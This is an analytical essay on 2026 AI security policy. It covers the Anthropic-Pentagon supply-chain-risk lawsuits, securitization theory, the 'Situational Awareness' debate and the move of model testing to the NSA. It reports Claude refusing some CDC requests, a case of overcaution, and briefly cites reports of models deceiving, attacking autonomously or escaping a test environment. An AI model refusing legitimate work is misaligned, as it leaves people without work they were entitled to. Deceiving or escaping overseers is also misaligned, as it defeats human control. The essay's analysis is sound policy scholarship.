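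Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness" by the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports those remarks alongside Rao's description of Claude as "a fundamental black box". In Henderson's view, a supplier must intend harm to qualify as such a risk, while Rao and Katsas seemed to think that an unpredictable product could be enough.

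#### Why the judges disagreed

The rulings conflict partly because one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person," so judges could reasonably reach different results on the same conduct. But the difference in wording does not explain why the courts also drew opposite conclusions about the government's motive.

The timing does not settle the motive, because Amodei refused the contract term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement, and the punishment came the next day. Hegseth's post is also ambiguous, since he both attacked Anthropic's rhetoric and accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The breadth of the orders is better evidence. A department that wanted only to remove a contract term had no reason to stop other companies from using Claude for unrelated work. This supports Lin's conclusion about the measures before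 her, but it is less relevant to the narrower exclusion that the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

The judges also disagreed about Claude's refusals. Lin considered a 2025 incident in which Claude declined some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority in Washington saw such refusals as part of a pattern that justified the Pentagon's concern.

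The majority's reasoning could affect alignment work more than the contract dispute does. Laboratories train models to refuse some requests, and if refusals count as evidence of a security risk, a company that wants defence business has a reason to train military versions to refuse less. This might be an improvement if it removes mistaken refusals, since alignment researchers don't want models to refuse unpredictably either, but it would be a loss if it removes refusals that prevent real harm. The ruling gives a supplier little help in explaining to the Pentagon which refusals are mistakes and which prevent harm.

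#### Later steps

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges, or the full D.C. Circuit, to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives defence secretaries "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary at key points even though Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

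The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. Unless the court acts, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors.

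### Which threat was stronger

The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic by withholding its own money or by frightening away other customers. A rough calculation shows that these threats were unequal.

The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. When Anthropic raised money in February 2026, it said its annual revenue rate was $14 billion. At that rate, the contract would have supplied about 0.7% of its revenue.

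According to the evidence before Lin, Anthropic expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients connected with the Pentagon if all the measures took full effect. It also expected to lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue.

| | Amount per year | Share of revenue at $14 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.7% |
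| Business at risk, lowest reading of "multiple billions" | $2 billion | 14% |

The second threat is therefore about 20 times as large as the first. Anthropic's revenue grew quickly during 2026, so both percentages are too high for the year as a whole, but the ratio is unchanged. Even if the company had thought the measures had only a one in twenty chance of lasting, the expected loss would have equaled the value of a full year of the contract.

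Anthropic had an incentive to give the court a high estimate, though the government offered no evidence against it. The estimate also assumes the broadest version of the ban, including the part the government later admitted had no legal basis. In an earlier motion, the company had given a vaguer figure of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancellations. A loss of $300 million would still be three times the contract's annual ceiling.

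The designation did much less in law than Hegseth's post suggested. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an article on the law firm Wiley's website, reports that government lawyers told the court in San Francisco that the designation under § 3252 did not stop contractors from using Claude for customers other than the Pentagon. The lawyers also said it did not stop contractors from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, although the Pentagon might forbid that by other means.

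Before the legal questions were settled, more than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence. After the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that earned $1 billion from the Pentagon and spent $1 million on Claude would have little reason to risk its Pentagon revenue to test its right to keep using Claude.

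Fear of losing other customers was clearly the stronger pressure, but Anthropic kept both its limits. The company also had some leverage. Michael said in May that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor", meaning that it had depended on one company's AI in its classified systems, and promised that this would never happen again. Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* quotes him and an industry source who said contractors feared being disqualified over their past decisions and public positions. OpenAI's agreement made the Pentagon less dependent on one vendor, so the next laboratory to refuse a demand will be easier to replace.

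Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in ordinary negotiations, before anyone made a threat. According to Hegseth, its competitors had never raised the same concerns. Anthropic's concessions drew less attention than the two limits it defended, but they are better evidence of how a defence contract changes a laboratory's rules.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The government's case rests on civilian control of the military, the principle that elected leaders and their appointees, rather than suppliers, choose how the armed forces fight within the law. On this view, if the law permits too much surveillance, the remedy is a better law. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, states the position fairly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and "decline its business", but objects to a supplier that "reserves control over lawful military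 uses" of technology on which a mission depends. Todd Blanche, then the acting attorney general, wrote more bluntly in an April post, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, that operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

This argument has more force for AI than for most weapons, because a model may refuse an instruction for reasons its user cannot predict. Michael also told the court that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander under fire would see it as giving the company a veto.

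The case for Anthropic is compatible with nearly all of this. Amodei agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it replace Claude. If the Pentagon disliked Anthropic's terms, it could go elsewhere, and it had a willing competitor by the end of the day. Instead, it labeled an American company a "supply chain risk", a designation Congress had designed for saboteurs, and senior officials said publicly that they were angry about the company's statements. If the government may do this, suppliers have very little freedom to refuse its terms. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand. The next target might be a laboratory that reports a dangerous flaw in a model the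 Pentagon is already using.

The democratic argument justifies ending the contract. It also partly justifies the exclusion that the D.C. Circuit upheld, because a limit in a subcontractor's terms can bind the military as firmly as one in a direct agreement. It does not justify stopping the Treasury from using Claude for office work, or cutting Anthropic off from every company that sells something to the armed forces. For those measures, Lin's finding of retaliation is much more convincing than the government's explanation. The designation under the 2018 Act is a harder case, and the full D.C. Circuit could reasonably decide it either way, but the Pentagon never explained why its ordinary powers to choose suppliers and set conditions for its contractors were not enough.

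Former security officials took Anthropic's side in court as well as in the letter to Congress. The D.C. Circuit's opinion lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one, Thayer's, supporting the government. The 15 include briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, from former national security officials, and from Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, with a think tank. The number of briefs doesn't show which side is right, but the fact that some retired officers opposed the Pentagon in court is evidence against the view that retired officers will carry its wishes into the AI industry.

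## How treating AI as a security threat changes policy

Hegseth punished Anthropic partly under a law that, in Judge Lin's reading, Congress wrote to stop covert sabotage. An official who wants to take such a step against a domestic company has to convince others that something vital is at risk. Political scientists call this process securitization, in which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival and exceptional measures then seem justified. A former general or intelligence chief can influence AI policy this way by persuading people to see AI chiefly as a contest between states, without asking a laboratory for a favour.

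### How an issue becomes a security matter

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, known as the Copenhagen School, set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how people come to treat a threat as a matter of survival, rather than how dangerous it really is. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the difference with traffic accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorists do. Governments have suspended rights and fought wars over terrorism, while most people accept road deaths as a part of life.

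The central idea comes from the philosopher J.L. Austin, who noticed that some statements change the world instead of describing it. People who say "I do" at their wedding, for example, marry by saying it. Wæver thought that leaders do something similar when they call an issue a security threat. *Securitization Theory*, by Baele and Thomson, quotes him as saying that these leaders claim "a special right to use whatever means are necessary" to stop it. The issue then leaves ordinary politics, where legislators would debate it and weigh it against other uses of public money.

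*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) mentions a proposal that fits the theory well. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to speed up work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

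| Part of the theory | What it means | In the commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Securitizing actor | Who declares the threat | The commission |
| Referent object | What has to survive | The United States as a leading power |
| Threat | What endangers it | China developing AGI first |
| Audience | Who must accept the claim | Congress, which would have to pay |
| Exceptional measure | What the claim would justify | A crash programme on the scale of the atomic bomb |

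The commission had made only what the theory calls a securitizing move, since an issue is not securitized until the audience accepts the claim. Many rules that mention national security are made without securitization and don't require it. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, made developers of the largest models report on their training and tests, which Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare to ordinary regulation of medicines and aircraft. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

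Several audiences may be involved, and they may disagree. Civilian agencies and some businesses acted quickly on Hegseth's claim that Anthropic was a risk, while the courts later divided over it. Baele and Thomson report that later scholars criticised the Copenhagen School for treating audiences as passive and for focusing too much on speeches. Building a fence or linking two databases can turn migration into a security matter without a minister announcing anything. Similarly, a laboratory that gets security clearances for its staff and puts its models on classified networks helps securitize AI, even if its executives never mention China.

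The Copenhagen School generally wanted issues to return to ordinary politics, because leaders can use a supposed emergency to escape democratic limits. Other scholars reply that some emergencies are real. The history of HIV/AIDS supports both sides. Stefan Elbe, as summarised by Baele and Thomson, argues that treating the epidemic as a security threat can raise awareness and money, but also favours national responses over international cooperation and moves the work from civil society towards military and intelligence organisations. Armies have better reasons to be involved in AI than in HIV/AIDS, because they can use AI as a weapon. Elbe's concern about cooperation applies to AI more directly, because a dangerous model, like a virus, could harm people far from the country that failed to contain it.

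### Protecting a nation or protecting humanity

In macrosecuritization, a threat to something larger than a state, such as a civilisation or all of humanity, becomes the main danger around which people organise their smaller fears. The Center for AI Safety attempted this in 2023 with a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Attempts to present something as a threat to all of humanity start at a disadvantage. *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (Buzan and Wæver, 2009) reviews the Copenhagen School's reasons for expecting most securitization to happen among states and similar groups. States can easily present each other as threats, but someone who speaks for humanity has trouble finding an audience able to act, because there is no world government to accept the claim. The great powers have to accept it together.

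Nathan Sears, in a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto (2023), asked why states so rarely treat something as a threat to humanity. He studied ten attempts to get them to do so, over issues including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. In the failures, he found that the view that the technology endangered everyone and states had to restrain themselves competed with the view that a rival endangered the nation, which had to get ahead. When the second view prevailed, each power feared falling behind more than it feared the shared danger, and took steps that increased that danger.

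His clearest case is the atomic bomb. In March 1946 a committee reporting to Dean Acheson at the US State Department proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. According to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), it would have taken all the technology for making nuclear weapons out of national control while still allowing nuclear power. On 14 June, Bernard Baruch appealed on behalf of humanity when he presented an American version of the plan to the United Nations as "a choice between the quick and the dead". Lewis-Jones uses those words as an epigraph in *Addressing Humanity’s failure to establish Existential Security*.

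The Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear weapons failed largely because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who would give up an advantage first. The United States already had the bomb, and the Soviet Union would not agree to stop building one until the Americans had given theirs up. Each position made sense for a government that put its own state's survival first, but together they produced an arms race. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons from the years 1944 to 1951 for controlling other powerful technologies.

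Rivalry and a national framing went together in this case, but that does not show that the framing caused the failure. Two states that already distrust each other will describe new weapons in national terms and also struggle to agree on controls. In a forum post, *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, a scholar who builds on Sears writes that President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If so, better arguments in Washington would probably not have saved the plan. Uchaev and Kvartalnov offer another explanation in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*. They argue that policymakers in a world of sovereign states tend to "eternalize" such threats, as they did in the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992.

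Another difficulty is that Sears counts an attempt as a failure when states do not respond strongly enough to reduce the danger, which builds the bad outcome into the failure he wants to explain. One of his successes is the ozone hole, where states acted on a problem whose chemicals would not have helped anyone win a war. AI looks more like nuclear weapons, because a state that stops developing it may give up a military advantage.

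The forum post summarises *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article in the European Journal of International Relations, which argues that when a dangerous technology is new, people disagree about whether it threatens humanity. By the time they agree, armies and industries depend on it, and removing it has become expensive. Nuclear weapons went through this sequence, and the author thinks AI might too.

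Security policies made in the name of humanity have their own dangers. A government that believed one laboratory could kill everyone might try to justify watching all of them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mention mass surveillance as an extreme result of securitization. Hobson and Corry ask in *Existential security* (2023) whether protecting humanity from extinction would safeguard people or globalise power.

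### The argument over "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He thought it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons, and wrote that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". He worried most that China or another adversary might steal the weights of an automated AI researcher just before superintelligence arrived. He therefore predicted, and welcomed, a government-led effort that he called "the Project".

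He also argued that moving fast and guarding secrets would help safety by leaving time for caution later. A country with a lead of one or two years could spend six months of it on alignment at the most dangerous stage, but a lead of one or two months would be too short. The argument works only if alignment can be solved in about six months and the government is willing to use up its lead.

Critics in the AI safety community doubted that any government would stop racing once it was ahead. The Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German bomb and continued after the German effort had failed. During the Cold War, American officials worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour that did not exist. A government that has called something a race for survival may not notice that it is ahead, and if it does, its officials will find it hard to justify stopping.

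One critic applied Sears's thesis to Aschenbrenner's essay and counted 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI poses to humanity, while three described a race with China. The critic's main charge was that such writing helps create the race it describes, because officials who believe a race is inevitable will prepare for one and their rivals will respond. Aschenbrenner also dismissed a pause in a few words, as "clearly not the way", and then argued for the Project on the grounds that there was no alternative.

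His claim that superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence creates a further problem for his plan. If a nuclear-armed rival such as China believed the claim and learned of the Project, it would have a reason to attack before the Project was finished.

Some readers replied to the critics that there is nothing wrong with calling an outcome inevitable if it is. One conceded that Aschenbrenner had overstated his case by ignoring the option of treating AGI as a threat to humanity, but still thought he was more likely right than wrong about what to do. Others said the critics had not shown that the great powers would ever unite against AI. One argued that Republicans were likely to win the 2024 election, and that security officials might be the only people who could persuade the new government to take AI risk seriously. One critic replied that a national race is no safer just because a global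 agreement is unlikely, and that ordinary regulation is still possible without a race or a global agreement.

The critics made the stronger case on whether a government would use its lead to work on safety, though wartime projects are an imperfect guide. Their charge that the essay helps to create a race is harder to prove. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, was already describing AI as a contest with China in 2019. Aschenbrenner joined an existing argument and may have strengthened it, but nobody has measured by how much. His advice to protect model weights from theft does not depend on believing in a race, and some of his critics agreed with it.

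#### Predictions that may fulfil themselves

The policy writer Anton Leicht took up the same worry in early 2025 in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, a response to *Superintelligence Strategy*. That paper, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed that the great powers deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. Leicht uses "securitisation" more loosely than the Copenhagen School does. He calls AI more securitised whenever control over its development or use moves from civilian and commercial circles to the national security establishment.

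Leicht thought that people who predict securitization often gain from it. A leading laboratory that gets close to the government becomes harder for new companies to challenge. Defence contractors can win more business. Safety advocates may hope that Republicans who dislike regulating commercial products will accept rules for a strategic technology. Others then hear influential people talking about security and rewrite their proposals to match, so the shift may happen partly because so many people prepared for it.

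Leicht also gave reasons to expect it to be slow. Consumers and investors were already paying for AI progress, so the government did not need to. American laboratories were ahead without military direction. When President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of private investment in computing for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about its civilian benefits and risks. The Chinese government seemed to Leicht to treat AI companies more like carmakers than like arms manufacturers.

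Since then, AI has become more securitized than Leicht's evidence suggested, as the Pentagon's contracts with leading laboratories and its demands over the contract terms show. But he was right that commercial forces were strong, since Anthropic earned far more from other customers than the Pentagon had agreed to pay it.

These events do not show that the predictions caused the change. AI models became much better at hacking over the same period, which gave security officials their own reasons to take an interest. A researcher could test Leicht's explanation by checking whether policy followed influential essays and speeches even when capabilities had barely changed, or instead followed demonstrations of what models could do. The two influences may be hard to separate, because both probably mattered and the essays often appeared after models improved.

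### What policy documents reveal

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared policy texts from the United States, the European Union and China to see whether governments that all talk about AI "safety" mean the same thing by it. The texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include laws such as the EU's AI Act, government orders such as Biden's, and strategic statements such as China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

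Their program joined set phrases such as "high risk" into single terms and then moved through each text with a window 15 terms wide, recording which terms appeared together. Common words will often share a window by accident, so Guo and Zhang used a score that corrects for this, called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log₂ [P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x,y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, P(y) is the share that contain term y, and P(x,y) is the share that contain both. A score of 0 means that the terms appear together as often as they would by chance, and a score of 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose a text has 10,000 windows, with "safety" in 100 of them and "robustness" in 50. By chance, the two terms would share less than one window on average. If they share 20, the score is about 0.59.

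Guo and Zhang then drew a network of linked terms for each government. They identified the terms with the most links and the terms linked to other influential terms. They took the second group to show how a government puts its policy into practice.

| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Term with the most links | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety or security) |
| Most influential term | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
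| Closest terms to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) |

Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to make reliable, and China treats it as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese texts do not separate the two as English ones can. In Guo and Zhang's view, governments fail to coordinate because they regulate different things under the same name.

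The European result looks solid, since "health" shares 715 windows with "safety". The American result is much weaker. "Robustness" and "reliability" each fall in exactly 15 overlapping windows, the same number as a word that appears once, so each seems to appear only once in the American texts. The claim that Americans understand safety as good engineering may therefore depend on a sentence or two. "Finance" ranks among the most influential American terms although it appears only six times.

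The choice of documents matters even more. Military rivalry hardly shows up among Guo and Zhang's main American terms, but it is prominent in the 25 American texts that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded by hand. They distinguish threat language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent action, from risk language, which describes possible harms and calls for steady precautions. Passages about militarization made up 10.7% of everything they coded in a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and 1.6% in Biden's order. For regulation, the figures were 3.3% and 20.3%. A 2020 report by Congress's researchers had a higher share for militarization, 43.7%, as would be expected because its subject was AI and national security.

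Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the kind of institution explains the difference, with defence bodies talking about enemies and civilian departments about risks. The president's party may matter too, because most of the threat language dates from Trump's first term, though his 2020 order on the government's own use of AI was closer to risk language. They admit they have too few documents to settle this.

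Studies like these can show what officials chose to write down, how agencies differ, and whether the wording changes over time, but not whether an audience was convinced, how much money followed, or whether officials enforced the policy. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that practice may not match. But they go too far in saying that their results undermine explanations based on great-power competition, because two governments can define safety differently and still compete for the same chips. Counting words can also miss the most important phrases when they are made of ordinary words, such as "any lawful use", which was at the centre of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

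### Rivalry and agreement between states

Security language became more prominent in early 2025. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. ORF Middle East describes a wider turn from safety, which concerns accidental harm by a system, to security, which concerns attacks or misuse by outsiders.

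Treating AI as a security threat can make agreement harder through what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. A state that builds up its AI for defence cannot prove that it does not plan to attack, so its rivals build up theirs, and everyone ends up less safe. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that a state under such pressure will take less care. In the worst case, it might attack a rival's data centres to prevent an unbeatable lead.

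Yet in September 2026, after a summit with China, the United States announced that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Both countries still treated AI as a security matter. This fits poorly with a simple version of Sears's argument, in which national framings shut out cooperation, but a dialogue is a much smaller step than the controls Baruch proposed. Rivals have good reason to want a way to tell each other that an incident was an accident. A harder test would be whether either country accepts a limit on something it believes gives it an advantage.

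Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells better explain when national security is compatible with international cooperation. They argue that this depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on what it fears. A government that fears terrorists might make laboratories add safeguards against helping people build biological weapons, which would also protect other countries. The United States gave up its biological weapons because it did not want adversaries to acquire such weapons, and governments later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. A government that mainly fears losing to a rival has much less to offer that rival in a negotiation.

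If Guo and Zhang are even partly right about China, the US-China dialogue will go better when it deals with specific events. An American who proposes cooperation on "AI safety" may mean unreliable models, while a Chinese official may take the term to mean content that disturbs social order. Both can understand a report that a model has escaped from its developer's test environment.

The same distinction between fears helps to explain when a security framing speeds up AI development and when it slows it.

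| What officials fear most | What they are likely to do | Probable effect on development |
|---|---|---|
| A rival getting there first | Spend public money, approve data centres quickly, relax safety rules | Faster |
| Theft of model weights | Tighten security inside laboratories | Somewhat slower at home, and slower for anyone who hoped to copy |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Require tests and safeguards before release | Slower release, though research may continue |
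| Loss of control over AI itself | Seek shared limits or a pause | Slower, if rivals agree |

Officials who want to beat China may also want to keep discoveries secret, which slows research by stopping scientists from sharing their work. The NSA's reported request in late 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic pause their cryptography research shows that a security agency can ask labs to slow down as well as speed up. Leicht thinks heavy government involvement would slow American AI overall by driving away investors and weakening competition. That seems plausible for a government takeover on the scale of "the Project", but less so for contracts and quick permits, which leave private investors in place.

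## From public safety testing to classified testing

Officials who fear that criminals or hostile states will misuse AI usually want new models tested before release, and they must decide who runs the tests and who sees the results. In late 2023, Britain and the United States each assigned this testing to a small civilian AI safety institute. By the end of 2026, the US government had given the leading role to the NSA, which uses a classified benchmark.

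### Two institutes and their new names

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025 and changed its purpose. That June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its purpose too.

| Part of the remit | Britain, from February 2025 | United States, from June 2025 |
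|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Kept, as the main task | Kept, as the main task |
| Bias and individual rights | Dropped | Dropped |
| Crime | Added: a joint team with the Home Office, on offences such as fraud and child abuse | Not listed |
| Rival countries' AI | No separate task | Added: test it for hidden flaws and foreign influence |
| Regulation abroad | No separate task | Added: oppose foreign rules that burden American companies |
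| Alignment and loss of control | Kept | Not listed |

Both institutes already tested for weapons and hacking risks before they were renamed. They mostly lost work on fairness and rights, which is separate from alignment. The American institute also gained a competitive purpose, unlike the British one.

AISI's alignment research grew after its name change. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers, with backers including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon and Anthropic. AISI also kept testing for deception. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, mentions an AISI report from the summer of 2026 warning that leading models were showing unprecedented deceptive and autonomous attacking behaviour.

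CAISI has done less publicly visible work. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 named it as a partner in research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, so alignment remained part of American policy. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes Paul Christiano as CAISI's head of AI safety. But he recused himself from model evaluations when he took a seat on OpenAI's safety committee, so CAISI can no longer use its best-known alignment researcher to test models.

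Money explains part of the gap. CAISI had about $15 million in 2026, a third of it from a loan, while AISI had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The safety reports for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models each list several weaknesses that AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported problems privately, but Transformer also found that CAISI had little influence on what the government did about those models.

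AISI also has close ties to intelligence. In September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, as interim director. It has nonetheless published findings on cyber capabilities, the most sensitive subject. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model outperformed earlier ones and improved markedly in simulated multi-stage attacks. A director's background in intelligence evidently does not make a testing body secretive, and it probably matters more that AISI belongs to a civilian science ministry.

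### The fight over who tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and held it back from general release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Until then the Trump administration had mostly tried not to interfere with AI companies. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that CAISI would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change of approach.

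The White House had already removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, in April, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Later in May the Commerce Department took details of the new testing agreements off its website without giving a reason.

Spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The intelligence agencies had support from Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, who told a conference that "it would be insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, as Defense One (2026) reported. His argument for access does not settle whether the NSA should evaluate those tools before their public release.

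An early draft of the president's order would have given the government 90 days with a new model. Trump refused to sign it hours before the planned ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The version he signed on 2 June 2026 cut the period to 30 days. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, called the shorter period "a game changer" because laboratories could now comply without delaying releases.

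### How a model becomes covered

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a classified test and a voluntary programme for models that cross its threshold. The order calls these "covered frontier models".

| Step | Who acts | The developer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a threshold | The Treasury, the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency | None |
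| Determine what counts as covered | The NSA director, after consulting others | May ask about its own model, but cannot veto the answer |
| Give the government access, up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" get the model | The developer | Voluntary |
| Choose the trusted partners | The developer and the government together | Voluntary |
| Release the model to the public | The developer | The order requires no permit |

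The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to design all this. They had to consult several White House offices and the Commerce Department, acting through the standards institute that houses CAISI. The order never names CAISI. The list of people for the NSA director to consult when making the determination includes the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon representatives, but nobody from Commerce.

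The order is not quite clear about what the NSA director decides. It has agencies "determine the threshold" for covered models and then gives "such a determination" to the director, which, read strictly, means only the threshold. Defense One took this to mean that the director decides which models cross the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the director does both. The difference may not matter much in practice, because if the benchmark produces a score, whoever sets the threshold has settled most cases in advance.

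Under the order, the 30 days run up to the release to trusted partners, such as companies that operate power grids or banks, though press accounts usually describe them as the period before public release. Suppose a laboratory plans to give a model to its partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The government could have it from 1 September, two months before the public. Sacks is right that this need not delay anything if the laboratory would have spent September on its own tests anyway, but a laboratory that would otherwise send a finished model straight to its partners would have to wait.

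Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they have less choice about whether it is labelled as covered. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that the NSA would apply the label through "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model is covered without learning which test led to that result. The label might also alarm customers, even if the company never joined the programme.

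The director, General Joshua Rudd, is a serving officer. Most of the influence former officers have over AI companies is informal or depends on a company's decision to appoint them, but Rudd has a formal power to classify civilian products. He exercises it under a president's order and within a civilian-led chain of command. Feaver's principal-agent model fits this arrangement well, because the civilians above Rudd depend on his agency to tell them how dangerous an AI model is.

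### The instruction to CAISI

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's story, which relied on unnamed sources. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The stated worry was that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

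Later accounts of the instruction mostly trace back to that article, so they add little evidence. But when the Journal asked a White House spokeswoman about the instruction, she did not deny it, saying only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

On 26 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let CAISI continue its work and, "to the extent possible, allow its research to be published" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd argued that open findings help other researchers find weaknesses and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He did not object to the NSA's part. He praised its expertise, copied the letter to General Rudd and asked for the agency and CAISI to work together. In his argument, publication helps the United States compete with China, so support for open testing is compatible with a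 national security view of AI.

The pause was narrower, or shorter, than the first reports implied. On 8 July CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model that it judged to be about as good at hacking as an American model released in February. Later that month it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model. Anyone can download and modify these models because they are open-weight, so secrecy about them would protect very little. Even so, if CAISI publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models and keeps those of American ones private, the public will be less informed about the American models, which Americans use far more.

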